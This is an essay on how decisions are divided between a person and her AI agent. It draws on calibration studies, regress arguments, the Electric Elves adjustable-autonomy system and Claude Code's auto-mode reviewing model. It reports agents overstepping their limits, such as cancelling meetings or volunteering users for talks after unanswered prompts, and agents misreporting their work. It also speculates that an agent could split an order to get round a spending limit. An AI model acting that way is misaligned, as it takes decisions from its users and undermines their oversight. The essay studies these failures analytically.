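The image classifier's confidence scores were unusually accurate. They implied that it would classify 76.9% of the pictures correctly, and it classified 77% correctly. When Fügener and colleagues repeated the experiment with low-resolution pictures, its accuracy dropped to 54%, but passing the pictures it was unsure of to people still raised joint accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A language-model agent has to estimate its chances of success on much more varied work, and most of the models in the studies described earlier overestimated theirs.

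More recent models err in different directions. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated their own scores on programming tasks without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol rated several of its runs in the mid-90s when they scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. An agent that underrates itself would interrupt Mara with decisions it should have made. If her provider switches models, her agent could go from keeping too many decisions to asking too often without anyone changing its rules.

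According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), smaller models are generally overconfident whatever the task, and larger ones are overconfident on difficult tasks. The people in the picture experiment also misjudged themselves mainly on the hard cases. Part of the difficulty may be predicting one's own behaviour at all. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would refuse a question or find it difficult. The models generally did badly, and larger or more capable ones weren't consistently better.

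Some models learn from experience to turn down work. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half of them, and paid a dollar for each success and charged a dollar for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down roughly half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer jobs, and only slightly by getting better at telling which ones they could do. A personal agent that learned this way might become more cautious without learning which decisions Mara should make.

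Training looks more promising. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise problems they couldn't solve. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, gave the best trade-off between accurate self-assessment and preserving problem-solving ability. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar kinds of problem they tried. So overconfidence may be a temporary weakness of machine allocators, at least on tasks where someone can check whether the model succeeded.

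### Accuracy against enjoyment

In all of these experiments, a good allocation was one that produced more right answers. The hundred choices described earlier were scored the same way, so when Mara chose the detergent herself because she liked doing it, that counted as a mistake. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether allocators treat enjoyment as a reason when assigning tasks.

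In two experiments, 800 people played managers and each made 63 choices about whether to assign a project to a human worker or an AI. For each choice, they saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, from −35 to 35 points, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 to 100. The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, and sampled each model forty times per choice.

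They described the choices with the formula

$$P(\text{human})=\sigma\big(\beta_0+\beta_{\text{acc}}(x_h-x_{AI})+\beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho_h\big).$$

Here $x_h$ and $x_{AI}$ are the expected accuracies of the human and the AI, $\rho_h$ is the human's enjoyment, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The ratio $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$ is the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy.

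The 200 people in the first experiment, who had no information about the stakes, had a rate of 3.46. They gave enjoyment more weight when the worker would dislike the project (3.01) than when the worker would like it (4.05). Thirteen of the 21 models had rates significantly different from people's, and eight of those gave enjoyment less weight. GPT-5, for instance, usually chose the more accurate worker and gave enjoyment slight weight.

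The contrast was sharper in the second experiment, which labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. People's exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. All 21 models also shifted towards accuracy, 20 of them more than people did. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. For five models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning version of Grok 4.20), enjoyment never outweighed accuracy at high stakes.

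In the hundred choices, the agent was ten points more accurate than Mara on routine purchases. At the rate of 3.46, she should keep choosing the detergent herself if her enjoyment of doing so is above about 35 on the scale. At a rate above 20, which 11 of the models had at high stakes, even the maximum enjoyment of 100 wouldn't be enough. The models were acting as managers allocating an invented employee's work, and nobody had told them how much enjoyment should count. Mara could tell her agent how much it should count, but if she doesn't, the answer will depend partly on which model her provider uses.

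Collins and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have wanted an AI's help with any of the allocations, and most gave no sign that they would. Those who gave a reason mainly said that the task was simple enough or that they should make the decision themselves. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because they used language models to sort the written answers. Still, some participants evidently cared who did the allocating, regardless of how well it went.

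### From labelled pictures to a person's life

People are probably poor allocators in tasks beyond pictures. Estate agents judging flats were also badly overconfident, even though they were working in their own field with a bonus at stake. In the picture experiment, people saw the right answer a hundred times and got no better at delegating. Mara gets slower and vaguer feedback about her choice of doctor or savings fund, so she is probably not much better at telling which of these choices she will get wrong.

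The evidence that a machine allocates better applies less well to personal agents, because the classifier's success depended on pictures labelled with the right answers. Training on these had made its scores reliable, and the researchers needed the labels again to measure human accuracy and set the threshold. An agent can get similar feedback on deliveries, fares and missed appointments. For those, the 87% is some reason to expect that it could sort cases better than Mara, if it judges its own chances of success about as well as the classifier did.

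Suppose instead that Mara is deciding whether to move closer to her father. She will see only how the option she chooses turns out, and living with it may change what she wants. Nobody can label the right answer, so nobody can check the agent's confidence on such questions or show that it was right to keep the decision or hand it back. The picture experiment therefore doesn't show whether the person or the agent should allocate decisions like this one. It also differs from Mara's case because a wrong label cost every participant the same five cents, and participants presumably didn't mind whether they or the software labeled a picture.

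A closer test would give people an agent for several months, let some of them decide what to delegate, and let the agent decide for the others. The researchers would have to ask participants how well the division had suited them, and an agent that had been choosing what they thought about could have influenced their answers.

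## Who decides who decides: the regress and its limits

Suppose a trial like that showed that Mara's agent is better than she is at dividing decisions between the two of them. Someone would still have to decide whether to let the agent divide them. If the agent should choose the detergent because it chooses detergent better, and should divide the decisions because it divides them better, the same reason seems to apply to this further decision, and to the decision about who makes that one.

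| Level | The question for Mara's household shopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | Which detergent? |
| 1 | Who chooses the detergent, Mara or the agent? |
| 2 | Who answers the level 1 question, and when does the answer come up for review? |
| 3 | Who decides how the reviews work? |

Write $q_M(n)$ and $q_A(n)$ for how well Mara and the agent make decisions at level $n$. The argument from competence then has the form

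$$\text{for every } n:\quad q_A(n)>q_M(n)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the agent should hold the decision right at level } n.$$

The argument for letting the agent decide at every level assumes that it is better than Mara at every level. That is a factual claim, and it could be false at any of them. An agent might be good at buying detergent and sorting purchases, yet have little idea how often Mara wants a say in her own life. The argument also assumes that being better at a kind of decision entitles someone to make it. This is a claim about rights, and it too has to hold at every level.

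Even people who accept the premise at every level face a regress. To apply it at level 1, somebody has to judge whether Mara or the agent allocates better. By the same premise, that judgment belongs to whoever makes it better, and somebody has to judge that as well. So the premise alone never authorises anyone. In practice, one party already has the power when the question arises. If Mara has it, she may misjudge who allocates better, whereas the agent would be certifying its own ability.

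This *competence regress* is about skill. Two other problems are also described as deciding who decides, or how to decide, but they have different remedies. Mara can face a *deliberation regress* even when she has nobody to delegate to, because choosing a method of deciding takes time, and so does choosing how to choose one. A *guardian regress* is about trust. If Mara appoints a second agent to check the first, the second agent may be able to do the job but not do it honestly.

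### Deciding how to decide

Mara could pick a health insurer by reading all forty plans, using a comparison site, or copying her sister. She could first compare these methods, but then she would have to choose how to compare them, and so on. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether there is a regress problem here. People evidently stop somewhere, so Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes stopping rational.

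In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that the regress refuted a theory of the mind in which an action is intelligent only because intelligent planning came before it. The planning would need intelligent planning of its own, and so on without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress does not automatically refute a theory. Game theorists, for example, assume that all the players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, and they can restate this assumption without mentioning infinity. Mongin's main test for a regress of decisions is whether it reaches a level after which every further level recommends the same thing.

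He then argues that optimising, meaning always choosing the best available option, can fail this test. His model, adapted from earlier work with Bernard Walliser, is a firm that sets its output according to the wage rate $e$. A rule $r$ assigns an output to each wage. At level 1 the firm looks for the rule that maximises profit, $U(e,r(e))$. But it pays programmers to work out the best output, at the same wage, so at level 2 it maximises

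$$U(e,r(e))-C_1(e,r),$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the programming. Solving that problem also costs something, and the firm counts this cost only at level 3. No calculation in the series includes its own cost.

Suppose that a rule takes more effort the more different decisions it can produce. Mongin shows that the series then never settles, unless the best output is the same at every wage. For example, if the best detergent brand depends on the week's prices, a rule that checks prices takes more effort than "always buy brand A". Once Mara counts that effort, the better plan for a week in which A is cheap is just to buy A. But somebody has to know that A is cheap that week, so the price check becomes part of choosing the rule, and its effort has to be counted one level up. The same reasoning applies there and moves the check up again.

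Mongin concedes that this depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and he calls the result an argument rather than an impossibility theorem. He also describes a routine that does settle, though it might be grossly inefficient: optimise up to some level, then keep the rule that level recommended. Mara's quarterly hour of review would be such a routine if she never reconsidered it.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is more optimistic. Economists had begun to explain imperfect choices by saying that thinking is costly and that people choose the best way to think, given the costs. This looks inconsistent, since someone who can't find the best action would presumably struggle to find the best way to think. In Lipman's example, a person can take \$100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 otherwise. He has all the information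 needed to work out the prize's value, but he doesn't know the value. He could try to compute it or buy a book of algorithms, but he doesn't know how hard the computation would be or whether the book would help.

Lipman looks for a complete description of such a person's situation, including every way he could reduce his uncertainty and his uncertainty about each of those ways. The description starts with the available actions, $D_0$, and his uncertainty about them, $S_0$. Adding the ways he could investigate $S_0$ before acting gives a larger set of options, $D_1$. These bring new uncertainties, which lead to $D_2$, and so on. The hierarchy closes at a level where another round adds no new options.

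The finite levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough. A procedure could investigate something from level 0, then something that first appears at level 1, then something new from level 2, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, yet it is an option for someone who has all of them available. Lipman shows that the finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on no more than a fixed finite number of levels, and if each procedure stops after a limited number of steps. The limit on steps is reasonable for a person with a deadline, but Lipman finds it artificial where there is usually time for one more calculation.

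Without the restrictions, one can carry the construction on past all the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. It closes at a limit level $\alpha$ exactly when

$$\operatorname{cf}(\alpha)>\max\{\xi,\ \#H_d\}\quad\text{for every procedure } d.$$

Here $\operatorname{cf}(\alpha)$ is the length of the shortest rising sequence of levels that approaches $\alpha$, $\xi$ is a bound on how many levels one computation can draw on, and $\#H_d$ is the number of different computation histories that procedure $d$ can generate. When the condition holds, no procedure has enough steps and branches to reach $\alpha$, so every procedure has already appeared at a lower level. Lipman proves that there is always a level high enough to satisfy the condition.

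At that level, the person only has to choose the option that seems best to him, and thinking further is one of the options. So Mara can consistently say that one insurer seems best and that more research doesn't seem worth the evening, though she may be wrong about both. Lipman stresses that people's perceptions may be seriously flawed and that his proof doesn't show how to construct the complete description. He also stresses that the economist builds the hierarchy, so the person doesn't need to think through it. He notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, which is close to Mongin's point about costs.

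Lipman's theorem does little to resolve the competence regress. It assumes a single decider at every level, so it can explain why Mara may stop thinking, but not why her impression of what is best should count rather than the agent's.

### Guarding the guardians

Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules for self-interested people. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards could watch the first, but they would need guards too, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

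Some economists thought that good rules could make guards unnecessary. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by being the only one to change strategy, so they argued that such an equilibrium enforces itself. Hurwicz objects that this argument covers only legal moves. A player who can't gain from another legal move may still gain from cheating, so one has to analyse the "true game", which includes illegal moves. Mara's sixty-euro limit has the same weakness. An agent could get around it by splitting a ninety-euro order into two, a move she didn't consider when she made the rule.

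Hurwicz nevertheless thinks that the chain of guards can end. A physical device can end it, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. An honest guard with the power to discipline others can also end it. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors" and thinks that they exist but are rare. Ambition can also help. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers.

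He also describes circular arrangements for oversight. Officials police the citizens, elected supervisors oversee the officials, and the citizens can vote the supervisors out. Three guards could similarly watch one another, provided that being watched makes a guard honest, an assumption Hurwicz states openly. Three copies of one agent might not meet it, because whatever leads one to misbehave would presumably lead the others to do the same.

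The voters need to notice bad results and have the power to act on them, but they don't have to be better administrators than the people they dismiss. If Mara's role at the top resembles theirs, it doesn't require her to allocate well, so it is not enough to show that the agent allocates better than she does. She might allocate worse than the agent every time and still be a useful check, as long as she can tell when things have gone wrong.

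### How much the higher levels could add

The hundred choices described earlier put a limit on the competence regress. Perfect allocation gets 90.5 of them right, and the agent's allocation gets 89.2. A better allocator, a review of its work or a better way of picking reviewers can improve on this only by correcting misplaced choices. All the higher levels together can therefore add at most

$$90.5-89.2=1.3$$

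right choices a year, however many levels there are.

Suppose that each further level corrects half of the mistakes left by the level below. The levels add 0.65 right choices, then about 0.33, then about 0.16, and the infinite series sums to 1.3. If running each level takes time that Mara values at 0.2 of a right choice, she should stop after two. If one more level would take time she values at more than 1.3 right choices, she can stop without calculating further.

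This weakens the case for also giving the agent the higher levels. If Mara keeps the right to review the allocation but leaves it unchanged, she forgoes at most 1.3 correct choices a year. She could lose more by using that right badly. For example, she would lose three a year if she took the allocation back into her own hands.

But the bound holds only while everyone agrees on what a right choice is. If an agent keeps all the gift decisions for itself because people rarely return the presents it picks, Mara gets six fewer right choices than the maximum by her own standard, but a reviewer who also judges by returns finds nothing to correct. Adding levels won't recover those six choices unless somebody at one of them asks what Mara wanted from the presents.

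The levels also have to make different mistakes. In the example, the agent misplaces about ten choices, seven routine ones and three gifts. If a reviewer's errors were independent of the agent's and it caught nine misplacements in ten, about one would remain. But if the reviewer is the same model with the same records, and the agent kept the three gift choices because it overestimates how well it chooses gifts, the reviewer will probably approve them for the same reason, and a third copy may too. Mara would then have paid for three approvals that amount to one judgment.

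More seriously, the calculation treats everyone's accuracy as fixed. Suppose an update lowers the agent's accuracy on routine choices from 95% to 80%. Mara gets 85% of them right, so they should now go back to her. Including the gifts, that would give 83.5 right choices, compared with 80 if the agent kept the routine ones. Noticing the change is therefore worth 3.5 choices, well over twice the supposed maximum for all higher levels. But after three years of not buying detergent, Mara may not know what a good price is, so she may not notice. If her own accuracy has meanwhile slipped to 75%, the agent should keep the routine choices, but only because she has lost the ability to do better.

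### Where it could stop

**A fixed rule** ends the regress by ruling out any further question about who decides. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney defends this kind of stop for people who are unsure which basic principles to follow, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. He argues that because of the regress, we must accept at least one norm that applies to everyone whatever they believe. "The user always decides what to delegate" could be such a norm for personal agents, but "the agent always decides" would stop the regress equally well. A rule leaves Mara in charge only if it names her, and even then the provider has authority over her if it wrote the rule and can rewrite it next month.

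Stopping when another level would take more effort than it is worth is a sensible answer to Lin's question about what makes it rational to stop. But it doesn't settle who should be at the top. Whoever happens to hold the last worthwhile level is in charge, so if that were Mara, it would be by luck. The rule may favour the agent, because Mara has only an hour a quarter to think, while software can think with little effort and could spend the rest of the quarter working out what she should see in that hour.

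The argument's premise fails at **a level where the right to decide doesn't rest on competence**. A patient with mental capacity may refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon. If Mara's right to set her agent's scope is like this, showing that the agent would set it better doesn't give the agent that right, and nobody has to decide who is the better judge of whether it would. She could still let the agent allocate most things and take that power back later. Stopping the regress here leaves her in charge by right, but that right needs another basis, such as the fact that the life in question is hers.

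One established response to the deliberation regress treats behaviour as rational if the deliberation behind it was rational. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) proposes keeping the levels of behaviour and deliberation separate instead. If what makes a decision good can differ from what makes a way of deciding good, then what entitles someone to decide might also differ between levels. This analogy offers only some indirect support, because Thorstad is writing about rationality rather than rights.

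**A different party**, such as a court, a relative or a rival company's agent, can stop the agent from judging its own case. Its errors may also be independent of the agent's, unlike those of more copies of the same agent. Whether Mara stays in charge depends on whom that party answers to. If she can dismiss it, the arrangement resembles the one between voters and officials in Hurwicz. Otherwise, the new party has authority over her in place of the agent, though perhaps it will use that authority better.

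Even if Mara has the final say over what she delegates, her agent still has to interpret her instructions. Suppose she lets it move her check-ups but not choose a surgeon, and her dermatologist's office offers an earlier appointment with a colleague who also performs surgery. The agent has to decide whether accepting would count as moving a check-up or choosing a surgeon, and whether to ask her.

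## Agents that decide when to ask their users

If the agent accepts the appointment with the dermatologist's colleague without asking Mara, it makes a decision that she would have made if asked. So when it chooses whether to ask, it also chooses which of them decides, which is a meta-decision about a single case. Mara's rules cover kinds of decisions, and she can't make them detailed enough to settle every case. An agent that asks only sometimes is therefore already allocating some of the decisions, whether or not she meant it to.

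Long before language models, engineers were building agents that decide when to ask their users. They call the field *adjustable autonomy*, the study of agents that vary how much they decide for themselves. In one of its best-documented cases, a research group tried such agents on its own members.

### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, a system of personal agents that a group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave its members in 2000. Each agent, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, acted for one person. It rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, put the user forward to give research talks, ordered lunch and posted the user's location on a web page. It sent questions to the user's workstation, mobile phone or handheld computer. The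 agents ran day and night, and ten people used the system heavily from June to December.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually predict this better than Friday, but asking interrupted people, and colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user when to ask. Each time a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether to consult the user.

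Early tests went well. In daily use, however, a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for an answer while everyone else wasted their time. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Several failures followed:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
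- One agent postponed a meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, again after a question had gone unanswered.

With both the research meeting and the talk, Friday asked first, then treated five minutes of silence as permission to do something drastic. A rule about when to ask also needs to cover what the agent may do when nobody replies.

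### Ask, wait, then act

The researchers replaced the trees with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of steps for passing a decision between the agent and other parties. These can include steps that buy time, such as postponing a meeting. The strategy $H(5)A$, for example, gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent act. The failed version had used this strategy for every decision it had learned to ask about. The new version picked the strategy with the highest expected utility in each situation.

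For "ask, wait until time $T$, then act", and with the quality of each party's decisions held constant for simplicity, the expected utility is

$$EU=\int_0^T p(t)\,\big(Q_H-W(t)\big)\,dt+\Big(1-\int_0^T p(t)\,dt\Big)\big(Q_A-W(T)\big).$$

Here $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, $p(t)$ gives the likelihood of a reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ is the penalty for waiting until $t$. The first integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the rest covers the case where no reply arrives in time.

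Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's own decision about the dermatologist's offer is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. Other patients want the slot, so waiting costs 1 after one hour, 3 after two and 7 after three. To keep the sums simple, Mara replies only on the hour, and each hour there is a 50% chance that she does so if she hasn't already. If the agent waits up to two hours, the result is

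$$0.5(10-1)+0.25(10-3)+0.25(4-3)=6.5.$$

The same calculation gives the other values below, including those for a day when she is at the hospital with her father and has only a 10% chance of replying each hour.

| Strategy | 50% chance of a reply each hour | 10% chance of a reply each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, wait one hour, then act | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Ask, wait two hours, then act | 6.5 | 2.3 |
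| Ask, wait three hours, then act | 6.3 | −0.4 |

On an ordinary day the agent should ask her and give her two hours to reply. On the hospital day it should accept or decline without asking because she is slow to answer her phone, even though her judgment is still worth more than twice as much as its own.

Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then acting scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for acting immediately. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both strategies scored 14.6. If replies took long enough on average, Friday made all the decisions itself.

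This result can change if the agent can get more time. Suppose the dermatologist's office will hold the slot for ten hours, at a loss of 1 in goodwill, and waiting during the hold does no other harm. Even with a 10% chance of a reply each hour, Mara will probably answer before the hold ends, and the strategy is worth 6.9. Whether she gets to decide therefore depends partly on whether the agent's designers thought of having it ask the office to wait.

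Friday had to allow for users who moved around and for meetings that had already been postponed. The researchers used a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the rewards and penalties involved. The model for each meeting had 2,800 situations, and a standard algorithm found the best action for each one. In one plan, Friday asked the user, waited, and, if no answer came, postponed the meeting by fifteen minutes on its own. The researchers set the penalties so that Friday would never postpone a meeting four times.

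Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were postponed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the postponements on their own. They never repeated the earlier disasters, and most of their remaining errors were asking a few minutes too soon. The researchers were judging their own system, partly as its users, and they acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to say whether its decisions were the best possible. Some users also adapted to the agents, arriving a minute or two early for fear that their agent would decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

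The system maximised the expected utility of the whole team, and the designers chose how heavily to penalise each bad outcome. As they increased the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of situations in which Friday asked first rose and then fell. Friday acted alone when the penalty was low because its mistakes mattered little, and when it was high because a slow reply was too great a risk, even though its own judgment was then poor. Whoever sets such penalties for Mara's agent can alter how often it consults her without changing any rule she wrote.

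Users got some of this control back through a separate tool, which let them forbid particular actions or require Friday to ask in particular circumstances. Some users banned moving meetings to lunchtime, for example. The algorithm then looked for the best plan within those limits. Users set the limits and the agent decided who would make each decision within them, which is roughly the arrangement Mara has.

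Choosing a speaker for the research meeting needed a much simpler method, because the circumstances hardly varied. The researchers replaced the Markov model with three lines of code that gave the team leader time to choose and then let the agent choose. When they replayed the logs, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other. Mara could read and correct a three-line rule about when her agent must ask, but she could hardly check a plan with 2,800 entries. For steady, repetitive decisions, she may lose little by insisting on a rule she can read.

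### Whether the person or the system should switch

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about a similar choice in cockpits and control rooms. Johnson (2025) describes it as "who can change the allocation and when". In *adaptive automation*, the system shifts control between itself and the operator, for example when the operator seems overloaded. Under some definitions, the operator can also initiate changes in an adaptive system. In *adaptable automation*, the operator makes the shift.

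*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes two experiments with 40 students each. The students watched for system failures, balanced fuel between tanks and kept a moving circle on a target, though a computer sometimes took over the circle task. In one experiment, a measure of the student's engagement, calculated from brain signals, triggered the switches between manual and computer control. In the other, students pressed the space bar when they wanted the computer to take over for ten seconds. Each experiment also had a comparison group whose members received another student's pattern of switches and couldn't change it.

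| Average result | Brain signals trigger the switch | Student presses the space bar | Student receives a space-bar user's switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in tracking the circle | 29.8 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Error in fuel levels | 159.8 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| System failures detected | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Reported workload | 58.6 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

Students who controlled the switching reported significantly more workload than either of the other groups. They also managed the fuel significantly worse than students who received the same switches without choosing them. The other differences in the table could be due to chance. Bailey and colleagues explain that students with the space bar had the extra task of monitoring themselves and deciding when they needed help. Those who pressed it most often also tracked the circle worst, though perhaps they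 pressed it because they were struggling.

The brain-based system improved awareness only among students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they trusted automation too readily. These students recalled more instrument readings when their own brain signals drove the switching. Otherwise, students using the system did no better than the comparison group.

By contrast, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, found advantages in letting users decide. In it, 24 army aviators did a similar set of tasks. When a computer model predicted that an aviator would have too much or too little work, the system either changed the automation itself or suggested a change that the aviator could accept or decline. Aviators who could decline understood the situation much better after a handover and relied on the automation more appropriately. The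 researchers also varied how much the display explained. Contrary to their prediction, the fuller display raised workload, and the best overall combination was a sparse display with handovers that aviators could decline.

Vogl and colleagues describe the dispute behind their experiment. Supporters of voluntary handovers argue that people who agree to a change can prepare for it and stay in charge. Critics reply that every prompt adds another decision, often at the busiest moment, and that a system that waits for consent can't help someone who has collapsed.

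The two sets of results are compatible. The system watched for the right moment and the aviators only had to give or refuse consent, whereas the students with the space bar also had to do the watching. Perhaps people benefit from giving or refusing consent but get tired from watching. This suggests giving Mara an agent that proposes handovers for her to accept or decline. But she would depend on it to propose the right ones, and she can't see most of what it handles, whereas an aviator can still see the instruments when the system suggests nothing.

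### How often current agents stop and ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks grew harder.

In a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to seek approval before an action. When users interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

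The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The number of questions also can't show whether the agent asked about the decisions its users most wanted to make themselves.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approval also gives users more to interrupt,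 and the figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

These numbers come from one company's product for programmers, who can often test the result within minutes. They also predate Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced a default mode that replaces much manual approval.

*Babysitting AI Agents* searched 163,487 posts, made in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, for complaints about agents that ask too little or too much. A language model found 6,623 instances in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 kinds. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking in 276 instances (4.2%), and stopped to ask when it should have proceeded in 81 (1.2%).

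Complaints about missing questions therefore outnumbered complaints about needless ones by more than three to one. People post about what annoys or alarms them, so this ratio doesn't measure how often agents make each mistake. *Babysitting AI Agents* showed 73 experienced users concrete scenarios, and how often they recognised each kind of failure from their own use was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

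The 73 users also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They rated needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated acting without permission as both serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds, users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Only 14 to 17 users rated each kind, and those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only imagined it.

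### The questions a user never sees

When the agent asks Mara a needless question, she is irritated and can tell it to stop asking such things. But if it fails to ask when it should, she may see only a booked appointment and have no particular reason to suspect that it made a choice she could object to.

A user may give distorted feedback if she notices the agent's needless questions more often than the questions it should have asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent meets 100 borderline cases, asks her about 40 and settles 60 itself. Twenty of the questions are needless, and each does her 1 unit of harm. She would have wanted to decide ten of the cases it settled, and losing each of those decisions does her 5 units of harm. The needless questions do 20 units of harm in total and the missing ones 50, so the agent should ask more. But if she notices all the needless questions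 and only two of the missing ones, she sees 20 units of harm from needless questions and 10 from missing ones. She will tell the agent to ask less, and if it follows her feedback faithfully, it will become worse at knowing when to consult her.

The first version of Friday learned from a similar sample, because its users told it whether to act alone only on the kinds of decision it had brought to them. Once it stopped asking about a kind of decision, it would also have stopped learning their views on it, unless someone noticed a mistake and complained. Mara can't find out that the agent's judgment about when to ask has got worse. Mou and colleagues described the reverse problem, in which a system that rarely defers to a person can't find out that the person's judgment has improved.

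A log of the agent's actions would help, but it would probably omit many of the decisions that matter. If the agent declines the earlier appointment, nothing in her calendar changes. If it doesn't pass on a cheaper insurance offer, there may be no action to record. The log also has to be accurate, and in *Babysitting AI Agents* about 10% of the reported failures involved agents that misstated what they had done. One claimed to have updated fifteen files when it had updated fourteen.

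Mara could instead make a rule that the agent always asks before choosing a surgeon. The Electric Elves' users could rely on such rules because the rules referred to things the system recorded directly, such as a meeting time of 12 o'clock. Mara's rule depends on how the agent classifies the appointment with the dermatologist's colleague. If the agent files it under "check-ups", it won't ask her, even though by its own classification it has followed the rule.

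## Permission prompts answered by a second model

A second model could check how Mara's agent classified the appointment before the agent accepts it. Some coding agents already work this way. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its users before it changed a file or ran a command. Now a separate model reviews most of the riskier actions instead, unless the user or her employer chose another setting. This is the clearest case so far of a meta-decision passing to software, because the reviewing model largely determines which actions a person sees.

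### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls this setting *auto mode*, and the older one, in which the user answers the prompts, *manual mode*. In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through the same checks in the same order, according to Anthropic's documentation:

1. If the action matches a rule that the user has written, that rule normally settles it. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
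2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. The reviewing model judges nearly everything else, including web requests and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.
4. If the model blocks an action, the agent learns why and either looks for another way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action.

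Users can't change the limits of three and twenty, and auto mode ignores some of their own rules while it is on. Many programmers had written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these rules because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewing model, according to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Here the provider overrules users only to add checks, so their rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply.

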